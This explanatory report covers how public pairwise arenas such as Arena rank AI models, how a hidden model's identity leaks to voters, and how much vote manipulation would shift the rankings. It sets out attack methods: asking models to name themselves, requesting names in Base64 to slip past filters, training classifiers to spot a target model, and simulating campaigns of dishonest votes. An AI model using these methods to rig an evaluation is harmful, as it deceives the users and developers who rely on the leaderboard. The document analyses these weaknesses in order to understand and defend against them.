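# Identity leakage and selective submission in blinded pairwise model arenas

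## How blinded pairwise arenas turn votes into a ranking

A pairwise arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, two models answer it side by side under the labels A and B, and the visitor picks the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. Each comparison is called a battle. The operator computes one score per model from all the votes and publishes the scores as a leaderboard. The best-known site is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. It began with large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and now also has separate leaderboards for images, video, web search and coding.

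Before arenas, developers mostly compared models on fixed sets of questions with known answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which describes the platform's method, identifies two weaknesses in such tests. The questions can end up in a model's training data, and many everyday requests have no single right answer. In an arena, each user asks their own questions and judges the answers. LMArena said in 2025 that around 70% of each month's prompts were fresh.

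### From research project to company

Chatbot Arena started at LMSYS, a research group that began as a collaboration between Berkeley and four other universities, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the platform by Singh and colleagues. It collected its first votes in April 2023 and had about 240,000 by January 2024. In September 2024 it moved to its own website, a change that LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented as a way to give it more independence. Its founders announced a company in April 2025.

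PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) reported the first funding round in May 2025. Bloomberg's unnamed sources put the valuation at $600 million. LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million on 6 January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, which it called nearly triple the earlier one, so Bloomberg's figure was about right. The company renamed itself Arena on 28 January. UA.News's *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*, relaying TechCrunch, reported that it raised $200 million at that valuation in October 2026.

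Arena's revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service on sale since September 2025 that gives AI developers and other firms detailed analyses of how models fare with Arena's users. Arena reported annualized revenue of $30 million in December 2025. By June 2026, it reported $100 million, with more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes to date.

The AI laboratories that LMArena ranks are also its customers. LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models, and all three compete on the leaderboard. When the founders started the company, they promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". Outsiders can check this only in part. LMArena published its ranking code as *Arena-Rank* and releases a fraction of its votes, so anyone can rerun the calculation on those votes but must trust the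 company about the rest.

### One battle, from prompt to counted vote

Suppose a user asks for a polite email declining a wedding invitation. The site draws two models and shows their answers side by side. In 2023 and 2024, voters could choose "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad" (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). A user who cannot decide may keep chatting with the same pair. After the vote, the site reveals both models' names and draws new models for the next prompt (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*). Voters have no marking guide. Chiang and colleagues thought it hard to make a crowd of strangers follow one, and easier to ask them which of two answers they preferred.

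Blinding, which hides the models' names until the user has voted, is meant to keep reputation out of the result. Someone who pays for one assistant, or has just read that a new model is the best in the world, may judge its answer more generously. Much of a model's reputation comes from leaderboards, so without blinding, a high rank could attract votes that help keep it high. Arena also lets users choose two models by name and compare them openly, but Arena's *FAQ* says that those votes do not count towards the rankings.

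Not every blind vote counts either. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes several filters:

- Arena keeps only a limited number of battles for each of the most repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of votes.
- It drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, under 4% of votes.
- Since September 2025 it has removed voters whose choices look statistically arbitrary. Chiang and colleagues had tested an early method for this, which compares a user's votes with everyone else's votes on the same pairs.

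A newer source of votes needed more than a filter. Since March 2026 Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began to count those votes. It found two distortions in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects along with the scores and takes them out. (It treats length and formatting in a similar way, under the name style control.)

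One test of whether the surviving votes reflect quality comes from Chiang and colleagues, who had Berkeley graduate students re-judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students worked blind, checked facts with search engines and took three to five minutes per battle. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The agreement is decent, but the test was easy because one model was clearly stronger in every battle, and coin-flipping would already agree about half the time. The results therefore give little idea of how well voters separate two leading models of nearly equal strength.

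A vote also records a preference between two texts on one occasion, which falls short of measuring a model's disposition, or stable tendency to behave in a certain way. A model that calls almost every poem brilliant, including the bad ones, has a disposition to flatter, but an amateur poet may well vote for the flattery. A model that is asked to find duplicate photos and deletes them without checking may have a disposition to exceed its instructions, but a voter who only compares two replies may never find out about the deletion. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that their study concentrated on helpfulness and overlooked safety.

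### From votes to points

The votes form a long list of results, and most pairs of models have met only some of the time. To get a ranking out of this, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for exactly this sort of paired comparison. It assigns each model one number, its strength *s*, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

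$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_B - s_A}}$$

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. To find the strengths, a computer tries values for all the models at once and gives each vote a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability those values gave its outcome. Less probable outcomes therefore get larger penalties. If the values gave A a 64% chance of beating B, the penalty is 0.45 if A won and 1.02 if B won. The published strengths are the values with the smallest total penalty. Chatbot Arena first used Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry strengths because they considered them better for statistical estimation.

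Raw strengths are awkward to read, so Arena stretches them onto a chess-like scale on which 400 points mean tenfold odds of winning. With *R* for the arena score, the formula becomes:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model odds of 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to 1, so it should win about 64% of decisive votes (1.78/2.78). A 50-point lead gives an expected share of 57%, and a 10-point lead a little over 51%.

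The formula implies that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1, even if A and C have never been compared directly. This is how one leaderboard can rank hundreds of models. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score would change none of them. An arena score therefore measures how often people prefer a model's answers to those of other models, not whether the answers are good.

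### Intervals and tied ranks

Each score is partly luck because the number of votes is finite. Arena therefore publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score. If the votes were collected and scored many times over, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. Until July 2025, Arena computed the intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the votes many times, recomputing the scores and measuring how much they vary. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation. Halving an interval's width takes roughly four times as many votes.

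PyPI, the public library of Python software, hosts Arena's ranking code together with a sample result from 2025 data. These are its top five models, with the rank range that follows from the intervals:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 1124 | 1118 to 1131 | 1 |
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | 1098 | 1082 to 1114 | 2 to at least 5 |
| grok-4-0709 | 1093 | 1078 to 1108 | 2 to at least 5 |
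| o3-2025-04-16 | 1079 | 1073 to 1086 | 2 to at least 5 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest-20250326 | 1078 | 1071 to 1085 | 2 to at least 5 |

The last column follows a rule that Arena adopted in November 2025. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Arena calls this range the rank spread and treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. The raw rank beside it orders models by score alone and has no ties. Here the fifth-place model could be second, although it scored 20 points less than the second-place model.

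Chiang and colleagues proposed publishing only each model's best possible rank, but this favors models with few votes. These models' confidence intervals are wide and extend higher, so fewer rivals have intervals entirely above theirs. Showing the range from best to worst possible rank is less misleading.

A model can be clearly in first place even if voters prefer it only slightly. On the 400-point scale, the leader's 26-point lead over the runner-up means it would win about 54 of 100 decisive votes between them. The interval accounts only for random variation in which votes were collected. If a bias consistently shifts votes involving a model in one direction, more votes will narrow the interval around the wrong score.

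### Why unequal sampling is mostly fixable

Some pairs of models meet more often than others, partly by design. Chiang and colleagues steered battles towards the pairs where one more vote would reduce uncertainty most. In a simulation, their method needed 4,400 votes to estimate win rates as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also allows extra battles for new and leading models.

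How often each pair of models meets affects the fitted strengths because the Bradley-Terry model only approximates voters' preferences. If it described them perfectly, any connected set of pairs would lead to the same strengths given enough votes. But suppose voters are evenly split between A and B and between B and C, yet prefer A to C 70% of the time. No set of three strengths can reproduce all three results, so the fit is a compromise that depends on how often each pair meets. With these same preferences, the fitted chance of A beating C is about 63% if the three pairs meet equally often. It is 69% if 90% of battles are between A and C and the rest are split evenly, and 53% if only 5% are between A and C.

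Dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the site would draw that pair corrects this. A vote on a pair with a 90% chance counts 1.1 times and a vote on a pair with a 5% chance counts 20 times, so over many battles every pair has equal influence on the result. With this weighting, all three schedules in the example give 63%. The scores are noisier, however, because a few heavily weighted votes can move them. When Arena introduced an improved version of this weighting in July 2025, it reported wider intervals and more ties.

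The derivation in Chiang and colleagues requires every pair of models to have some chance of meeting, because weighting cannot correct for a pair that never meets. Arena's policy is therefore slightly too strong in claiming that the scores stay unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". The same policy puts at least one publicly available model in every battle, so two unreleased models never face each other. Neither do a model retired in 2024 and one launched in 2026. The ranking compares such pairs indirectly, by chaining their odds through other models.

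### What the ranking takes for granted

That chain holds only if the comparisons along it took place under similar conditions, but voters, for example, change over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million blind votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change in 2024, which is reassuring for a method that uses only relative verdicts.

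The mix of prompts is the bigger worry. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the open model Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming and 53% on film recommendations, which correspond to rating leads of nearly 600 points and just over 20. The samples are small, but the gap is large enough to show that a model's score is an average over whatever people ask and can change when the prompts do. Arena says that the battles it now draws from ordinary chats lean towards longer and harder prompts and towards coding.

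The ranking also assumes that the published scores weren't selected for being high. The interval around a score reflects the random variation in one model's votes. If a developer tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best result, that score probably owes something to luck as well as quality, and the interval doesn't account for the nine unpublished results. Arena does let developers test several unreleased versions under code names.

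Finally, voters have to judge the answers, not the models' names, so they must not know or guess which model wrote each answer. Reweighting cannot remove bias toward a name, because it corrects for how often two models meet and doesn't change the votes themselves.

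## How a hidden model's identity becomes known

An identity leak occurs when a voter learns or infers, before voting, which model wrote an answer. In the simplest case, the user types "Who are you?", one of the two answers opens with "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic", and the battle is no longer blind. Models also differ in which words they use most, how much bold type they use and how they decline requests, so even without asking, a voter who knows these differences may recognise which model wrote, for example, an email about a wedding.

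### Asking the model

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, measured how often asking works. The group came from Google and four universities. It reported the weakness to Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and then worked on it with the site's developers. The researchers put five questions about identity to each model 1,000 times. They counted a success whenever the model's name or its developer's name appeared anywhere in the answer. These are the success rates, in percent, for five models on four of the questions:

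| Model | Asked "Who are you?" | Asked which model it is | Asked for its model name | Asked what to call it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| claude-3-5-sonnet | 99.3 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| gpt-4o (May 2024) | 16.4 | 93.3 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| llama-3.1-8b | 17.3 | 40.0 | 99.1 | 6.4 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.0 | 54.5 | 67.3 | 0.0 |
| gemini-1.5-flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In Huang and colleagues' full results, "Who are you?" succeeded more than 90% of the time for 13 of 21 models and less than 20% of the time for five. They call it the most effective of the five questions and report over 90% success on every model, which is true of the seven models discussed in their main text but not of all 21. Users can improve their odds by asking more than one question, since the site lets them keep questioning the same pair before voting. For 19 of the 21 models, at least one of the five questions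 worked more than 90% of the time.

The answers usually contained only a family name, such as Llama, without the version. That is enough for voters who like or dislike a company to vote accordingly, but it is less useful to someone who wants to push one particular entry up the leaderboard, because several versions of Llama may be competing at once.

### What Arena's filter catches and what it misses

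Chatbot Arena's older defence was to discard votes from conversations in which a model's name appeared. Huang and colleagues pointed out that users could get around this by asking for the name in Base64. This code turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits, so a search for "Claude" would not find the name.

In July 2025 Arena strengthened the filter by having a language model read the conversations. The filter now labels a conversation as an identity leak if the user's prompts directly try to extract details about the hidden model. The changelog gives "What is your name?" as an example. Arena then drops the labelled conversations and others associated with them. In January 2026, after overhauling its data processing, Arena said it now applied this and other filters more consistently across all votes. The overhaul as a whole changed the rankings very little.

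Filtering votes by the user's intent works better than searching for names. An intent filter can catch a request for the model's name in Base64, which a plain-text name search would miss. It can also keep the vote of a user who asks to compare the subscription prices of Claude and Gemini, where both names belong in the answers.

The filter still has gaps. Its label covers direct attempts to identify a model, but a user can ask indirectly, for example about when the model's training data ends or whose usage rules it follows. A model can also identify itself without being asked. If a user requests a short story with a note about the author, one of the answers might end with a note about an AI made by Google. The older search for names would catch this case, but it is unclear from Arena's changelog whether that search still runs.

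The filter removes under 4% of votes, but that counts only the attempts it detected. Arena has not published a miss rate, so the figure sets no upper limit on identity leaks. Even when the filter removes a vote, the user has already learned how that model writes and may recognise it in a later battle.

Leaks that the platform itself causes are much easier to handle than leaks through recognisable writing, because the platform knows exactly when it revealed the models' names. When Arena launched its video leaderboards in August 2025, people voted in a public Discord chat server, where several users could judge the same pair of videos. The server revealed the models' names after two votes, so Arena could count only the votes cast before the reveal.

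### Recognising a model from a prepared question

Huang and colleagues also tested whether software could identify a model without asking it anything about itself. They set this up as a yes-or-no task: given a prompt and an answer, did the target model write it? (A person trying to promote or demote one model only needs to know that much.)

In Huang and colleagues' method, before visiting the arena, the attacker picks a prompt, sends it to every model many times and saves the answers. For each prompt and target model, the researchers took 50 answers from the target and 50 from a random mix of the other models, trained a classifier on 80% of these answers and tested it on the rest. They repeated this for 200 prompts of each of eight types, using 22 models.

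The features they gave the classifier were very simple. One was the answer's length. Another was a "bag of words", which is a count of how often each word occurs, ignoring the order. A third, called TF-IDF, also counts words but gives less weight to those that turn up in most answers. The classifier was a logistic regression, which has the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{target wrote it}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

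Here *x*₁ is the number of times the first word occurs, *w*₁ is the weight the classifier has learned for it, and *b* is a constant. Words get positive weights if the target uses them more than its rivals do, and negative weights if it uses them less. If the terms in the brackets add up to 2, the classifier's estimated probability is 88%.

On ordinary English prompts, the bag-of-words method was correct 92.0% to 95.8% of the time, depending on the target model. TF-IDF was correct 88.4% to 94.4% of the time, and length alone 63% to 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. To get above 95% for most models, the attacker has to choose prompts well. The most effective prompts asked for mathematics or code, were in a language other than English, or requested something that breaks safety rules, such as a plan for hacking a government database.

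These numbers are for an attack prepared in advance. Each classifier works for only one prompt, and identification is easier because a model's answers to the same prompt resemble one another. The preparation is still cheap. Huang and colleagues estimate that it costs at most $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts.

A flag from a classifier with 95% accuracy is also less reliable on a site with many models than in a test where half the answers come from the target. Suppose the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in both directions and the target writes one answer in 100. Out of 10,000 answers, the classifier flags 95 of the target's 100 and 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16% of the flagged answers are the target's. The attacker can improve on this by putting a second prepared question to the same pair of models. If the classifier's mistakes on the two questions are independent, an answerer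 flagged both times is the target 78% of the time.

A company has better tools for recognising its own model, and they could make recognition close to perfect. As Huang and colleagues note, it can log every answer its servers produce and look for a match. It could also train the model to respond in a peculiar way to a secret phrase, or add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that only the company knows how to detect.

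### Recognising a model from anything it writes

Ordinary battles start with fresh questions, so a classifier is more useful there if it works across prompts. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), then used 10,000 per model to train a language model as the classifier and kept 1,000 per model for testing. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With only two candidates, its accuracy ranged from 97% to nearly 100%, depending on the pair.

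To find out what gives a model away, they destroyed or rewrote parts of the answers and trained a new classifier on what was left:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or layout | 95.1% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| The words in random order | 88.9% |
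| Layout only, every piece of text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Vocabulary reveals much of a model's identity. GPT-4o often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often used "according to the text" and "based on". The first word or word fragment of an answer was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy. Layout also helps, as many of Claude's answers had no bold type or headings, which was less common among the other four models. But the translation results show that much of the difference is in the content of the answers, because translation leaves none of the original English words.

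Each classifier tested on rewritten answers had been trained on text rewritten in the same way. The figures therefore show that information about the author survives paraphrasing, but not that a classifier trained on original answers could identify the author of a paraphrased one.

The habits also carry over from one kind of prompt to another. In a separate test with four smaller open models, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on answers to mostly artificial prompts, and it scored 89.9% and 92.4% on answers to two collections of real users' requests. Arenas receive real requests, so these scores are probably a better guide than the 97.1%, although an arena has far more than four models.

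Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of the same Qwen model, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Models it wasn't trained on are a bigger problem, because it must pick a name from its list. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Anyone using such a tool on a site that hosts unreleased models would get many wrong names.

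### Whether newer models still differ

Models could in principle become so alike that this kind of recognition stops working. Training on text that other models wrote, as many developers do, can make models more alike. When Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

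The 2026 evidence suggests that models from the largest companies haven't converged to that extent. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) compared one model from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Using 799 open-ended prompts and a logistic regression, they identified which model wrote an answer 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy was still 56% after they had another model paraphrase every answer, trimmed the beginnings and endings, and removed all formatting, capitals and punctuation.

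The classifiers behind the 97% and 81% results were so different that the drop is not evidence that models have grown more alike. Comparing the simple word-count classifiers in the two studies is fairer. Sun and colleagues' classifier scored 85.5% with five candidates and 10,000 training answers from each. The one used by Modarres and colleagues scored 80% with eight candidates and only about 640 training prompts.

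In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used current AI models instead of a special classifier. They gave a model a single text and asked which model had written it, with no examples or list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each did so for about 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol for 59%.

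For the other eight companies, the best result was 35%. The three strong detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues link this to reports that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs. A verdict of "Claude" is therefore less reliable than the near-perfect score suggests, because the detectors rarely miss Claude's texts but also attribute other models' texts to it.

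None of them could tell versions apart. Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, and it usually picked an older model from the same company. Modarres and colleagues found a similar difficulty on a smaller scale, with 61% to 72% accuracy on pairs of Llama models. Specially designed prompts work better. *LLMmap*, a fingerprinting tool described in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from the replies to eight such prompts. So ordinary writing tends to reveal the company, but identifying the version takes deliberate effort.

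Claude Opus 5.5 recognised the makers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, although both models came out after it did. A private variant from OpenAI or Google may well be recognisable as its maker's work on its first day in an arena. Nobody seems to have tested this on real private variants, however, and the texts in Desai and colleagues' study were longer and more literary than most chat answers. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns that attribution is sensitive to the prompt, the model's background instructions and the text-generation settings. A developer can change all of these between an arena test and the public release.

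### Code names and other outside clues

A code name reveals nothing before the vote, because the site hides it until then. A user who sees the same code name at the end of several battles knows that one model wrote all those answers. They can then study its habits, compare notes with others online, or ask it who made it the next time they suspect they are seeing it again. (Singh and colleagues used this last method to count companies' private variants.) If people on social media agree that the model is Google's, that guess leaks its identity only to voters who can recognise the model's style while its name is hidden.

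The image model "nano-banana" shows how much attention a code name can attract. On 26 August 2025 Arena added Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image-Preview to two image leaderboards with "nano-banana" beside it, which tied the code name to Google. A week later Arena reported that nano-banana had brought in so much traffic that people were requesting images in a part of the site that couldn't produce them, and that Arena had to filter out those requests. Visitors who come to try one famous model have a reason to look for it in every pair. But Arena's entries don't show how many of them knew who made nano-banana before the announcement, so the case doesn't prove that voters identified a hidden model before its release.

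Refusals may be another clue. Prompts that break safety rules were among those that worked best for Huang and colleagues' classifiers. They did not isolate the reason, but a likely one is that some models decline in a stock phrase, some give a long explanation and some comply. This would make refusals especially hard to judge blind, since a voter judging how a model handles a dangerous request has to read the wording that may identify it.

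Response speed could also help reveal a model's identity. A model that reasons through a problem before it answers starts writing later than one that doesn't, and a regular user may know which models are slow. The site could prevent this by holding back the faster answer until both are ready. No published study appears to have measured how much voters learn from speed.

### What an ordinary voter can recognise

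A classifier trained on 10,000 examples per model is a poor guide to how well an ordinary voter can recognize a model, and many voters are presumably reading for content rather than style. But voters learn a little about how the models write with every vote, because the site reveals the names straight afterwards. Someone who votes every day sees hundreds of these reveals, and someone who pays for one assistant knows at least that one's style well.

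There is very little direct evidence on how well people can recognise a model from its writing. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that Sun and the other researchers tried the task themselves and were right only 60% to 70% of the time when choosing between two models. Guessing gives 50%, so a person would be expected to score this well by recognising the model in 20% to 40% of cases and guessing in the rest. The trial was informal, and the participants study the subject. Nobody appears to have run such a test on arena voters, so the share of votes that rest on a recognised model is unknown.

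Studies of a related question, whether people can tell AI writing from human writing, have produced very different results. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgements of news texts and could not reliably tell the two apart. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators were right 87.6% of the time across 16 collections of texts in nine languages. This difference suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the reader and the text. The same is probably true of recognising models, in which case an average over all voters would hide a minority who are good at it.

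Arena's data show that when the site turns an ordinary chat into a battle, voters favour models from the same company as the model they have just been talking to. They may recognise a familiar style, whether or not they can identify the model, or a model from the same company may continue the conversation more smoothly. Arena's correction removes the average advantage but does not show which explanation is right.

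Arena could easily measure how often voters recognize which company's model they are reading. It could ask a small random sample of voters which company they think wrote each answer, then compare their guesses with chance. Asking after the vote but before the names appear would keep the question from influencing the choice. The results would also show whether frequent voters guess more accurately.

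Voters are catching up with classifiers at identifying models, since a voter can now paste an answer into another chatbot and ask who wrote it. The detectors' explanations that Desai and colleagues collected also include clues that a person could check unaided. According to these explanations, GPT models use curly quotation marks and leave out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. These habits were observed in stories and articles and may not all appear in chat answers. It is unknown how many voters try to identify models in these ways, and most have little reason to unless they want to move a model up the leaderboard.

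### Why filtering prompts cannot hide the author of an answer

A user might ask for a polite email declining a wedding invitation. One answer begins with "Certainly!" and offers three versions under bold headings, and the other is four plain sentences. If the voter recognises either style, the identity has leaked. A filter that looks for attempts to uncover a model's identity would not remove the vote, because the request contains no such attempt.

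A stricter prompt filter wouldn't make models harder to recognize from their answers. The filter removes battles in which the user asked for a model's name, but its decision depends only on the prompt. For any prompt that passes, the two models' answers differ as much as they would without the filter, so a voter or classifier can tell them apart just as well.

If Arena instead used a classifier as good as the one in Sun and colleagues to drop every answer it could attribute, nearly all the answers would go and hardly any votes would remain. The remaining sample would also be biased towards models with a nondescript style.

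The remaining option is to change the answers before the voter sees them. Style control only adjusts the scores afterwards, so it leaves the answers just as recognisable. Sun and colleagues tried the mildest form of this change, instructing four open models to write either plain text without formatting or a single paragraph of at most 100 words. The classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4% and 93.0% respectively. Of the rewriting methods they tested on the five chat models, only summarising made a big difference. Even then, the classifier was right 58% of the time, and voters would be judging the prose of the model that wrote the summaries.

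## What recognised identities do to votes and rankings

A voter who recognises a model can react in several ways. Someone who has used Claude for a year may judge its answer a little more kindly without noticing. A fan or a critic may ignore the answers and vote for or against the company. An organised group may look for one model across many battles and vote to raise or lower its rank. All of these look like ordinary votes in Arena's data, but they differ in how strongly they distort a result and how many people would have to take part.

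### How much a familiar name helps

Two experiments with human raters suggest how labels affect people's judgement, although both compared human authors with AI rather than one model with another. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 245 participants rated advice labelled as human-written and 255 rated advice labelled as AI-written. The average quality rating was 3.91 with the human label and 3.60 with the AI label, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap didn't clearly depend on whether a human or an AI wrote the advice.

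If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating from the "human" group would be higher than one from the "AI" group about 57% of the time. On Arena's scale, a 57% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 50 points, assuming every voter sees the label. If only 5% of voters knew the name and reacted this strongly, the lead would be 2 or 3 points. This conversion is rough because people comparing two answers side by side may react differently from people rating advice on a scale.

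*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that author labels had little effect overall. Its 100 participants rated medical answers by doctors and by an AI system, each with a randomly chosen label. They did trust accurate AI answers more when the label credited a doctor. An arena vote is probably closer to the quality ratings in the advice experiment, since voters choose the better answer, not the author they trust more.

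AI judges have reacted much more strongly to real brand names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), swapping the labels "ChatGPT", "Claude" and "Gemini" moved preference scores by up to 50 percentage points. The Claude label raised scores and the Gemini label lowered them, whichever model had written the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) objects that the texts still carried each model's style, and that real names make it impossible to separate a judge's preference for itself from the effect of a brand's reputation. The second objection matters less for an arena, because blinding should keep out reputation too. The bigger problem is that the judges in this experiment were AI models rather than people.

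The effect should be weaker when a voter only suspects a model's name, because some suspicions are wrong. Suppose a fan guesses right 65% of the time, about as often as the researchers in the informal Carnegie Mellon trial, and always acts on the guess. The favourite then gets the bonus in 65% of those battles and its opponent gets it in the other 35%, which leaves a net 30% of the full effect. Wrong guesses also help models that resemble the favourite. If Claude's fans mistake Kimi K3 for Claude, as the AI detectors usually did, Kimi K3 will get some of their votes.

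Voters may also favour a style without thinking about which model wrote it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI models ranked answers to the same 200 medical questions with the authors' names hidden and with them shown. They favoured their own answers both times, and showing the names made this bias about 8% smaller. Most of the bias therefore came from something in the answers, such as style or formatting. If people behave similarly, a regular Claude user may prefer Claude's layout in a perfectly blind battle. Hiding the name more thoroughly wouldn't change that vote, and it's hard to call the vote mistaken, since the user may just like the layout.

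### What a few loyal voters are worth

Deliberate votes by fans distort the results more, because the quality of the answers no longer matters. Take a model that would win exactly half of its battles. In 5% of them the voter recognises it and always chooses it, and the other 95% split evenly. Its share of wins becomes

$$0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.525$$

and its score rises by

$$400 \times \log_{10}\frac{0.525}{0.475} \approx 17 \text{ points.}$$

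In the 2025 sample ranking from PyPI, 17 extra points would lift chatgpt-4o-latest from fifth place to third.

Critics who always vote against the model pull the other way, so only the difference between the two groups counts:

| Battles decided by fans | Battles decided by critics | Share of wins | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0% | 50.5% | +3 |
| 5% | 0% | 52.5% | +17 |
| 5% | 3% | 51.0% | +7 |
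| 5% | 5% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0% | 55.0% | +35 |

A famous company may gain nothing from recognition if as many voters dislike it as like it, while a smaller one with a devoted following gains a lot. The same share of loyal voters also helps a weak model more than a strong one. With 5% loyal voters, a model that would otherwise win 30% of its battles gains about 28 rating points, and one that would win 70% gains about 13, because the weaker model has more losses that loyal votes can turn into wins.

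A model's ordinary writing reveals its company far more reliably than its version, so votes cast out of loyalty to a company should raise the scores of all its models together. Such votes would hardly affect the order of two Gemini models but could move both of them above a Claude model.

The 5% is an assumption, not a measurement, and covers only votes that get past Arena's filter for identity leaks.

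### How many votes a campaign would need

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the Google-led study that measured how often models reveal their names, also estimated what an organised campaign could do. The researchers added dishonest votes to a copy of Chatbot Arena's records, which held about 1.7 million real ones, and never touched the live site. Their simulated attacker could tell whether an answer came from the target model 95% of the time and voted only when the target seemed to be present. These are some of the results:

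| Model and move | Votes it already had | Dishonest votes needed | Prompts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemini-1.5-pro-exp-0801, 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| gpt-4o (May 2024), 3rd to 1st | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| claude-3-5-sonnet, 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| claude-3-5-sonnet, 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| llama-13b, 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

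The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because, with 129 models drawn at random, each appears in only about one battle in 65. Among the top five models, six of the eight possible one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving gpt-4o down from third to fourth took the most votes, 3,125.

Arena has collected many more votes since then, and the rank of a model with many votes is harder to change. But a newly released model starts with few votes, and Arena allows extra battles for new models. People trying to manipulate a model's rank in its first days would therefore encounter it more often and have fewer honest votes to outweigh.

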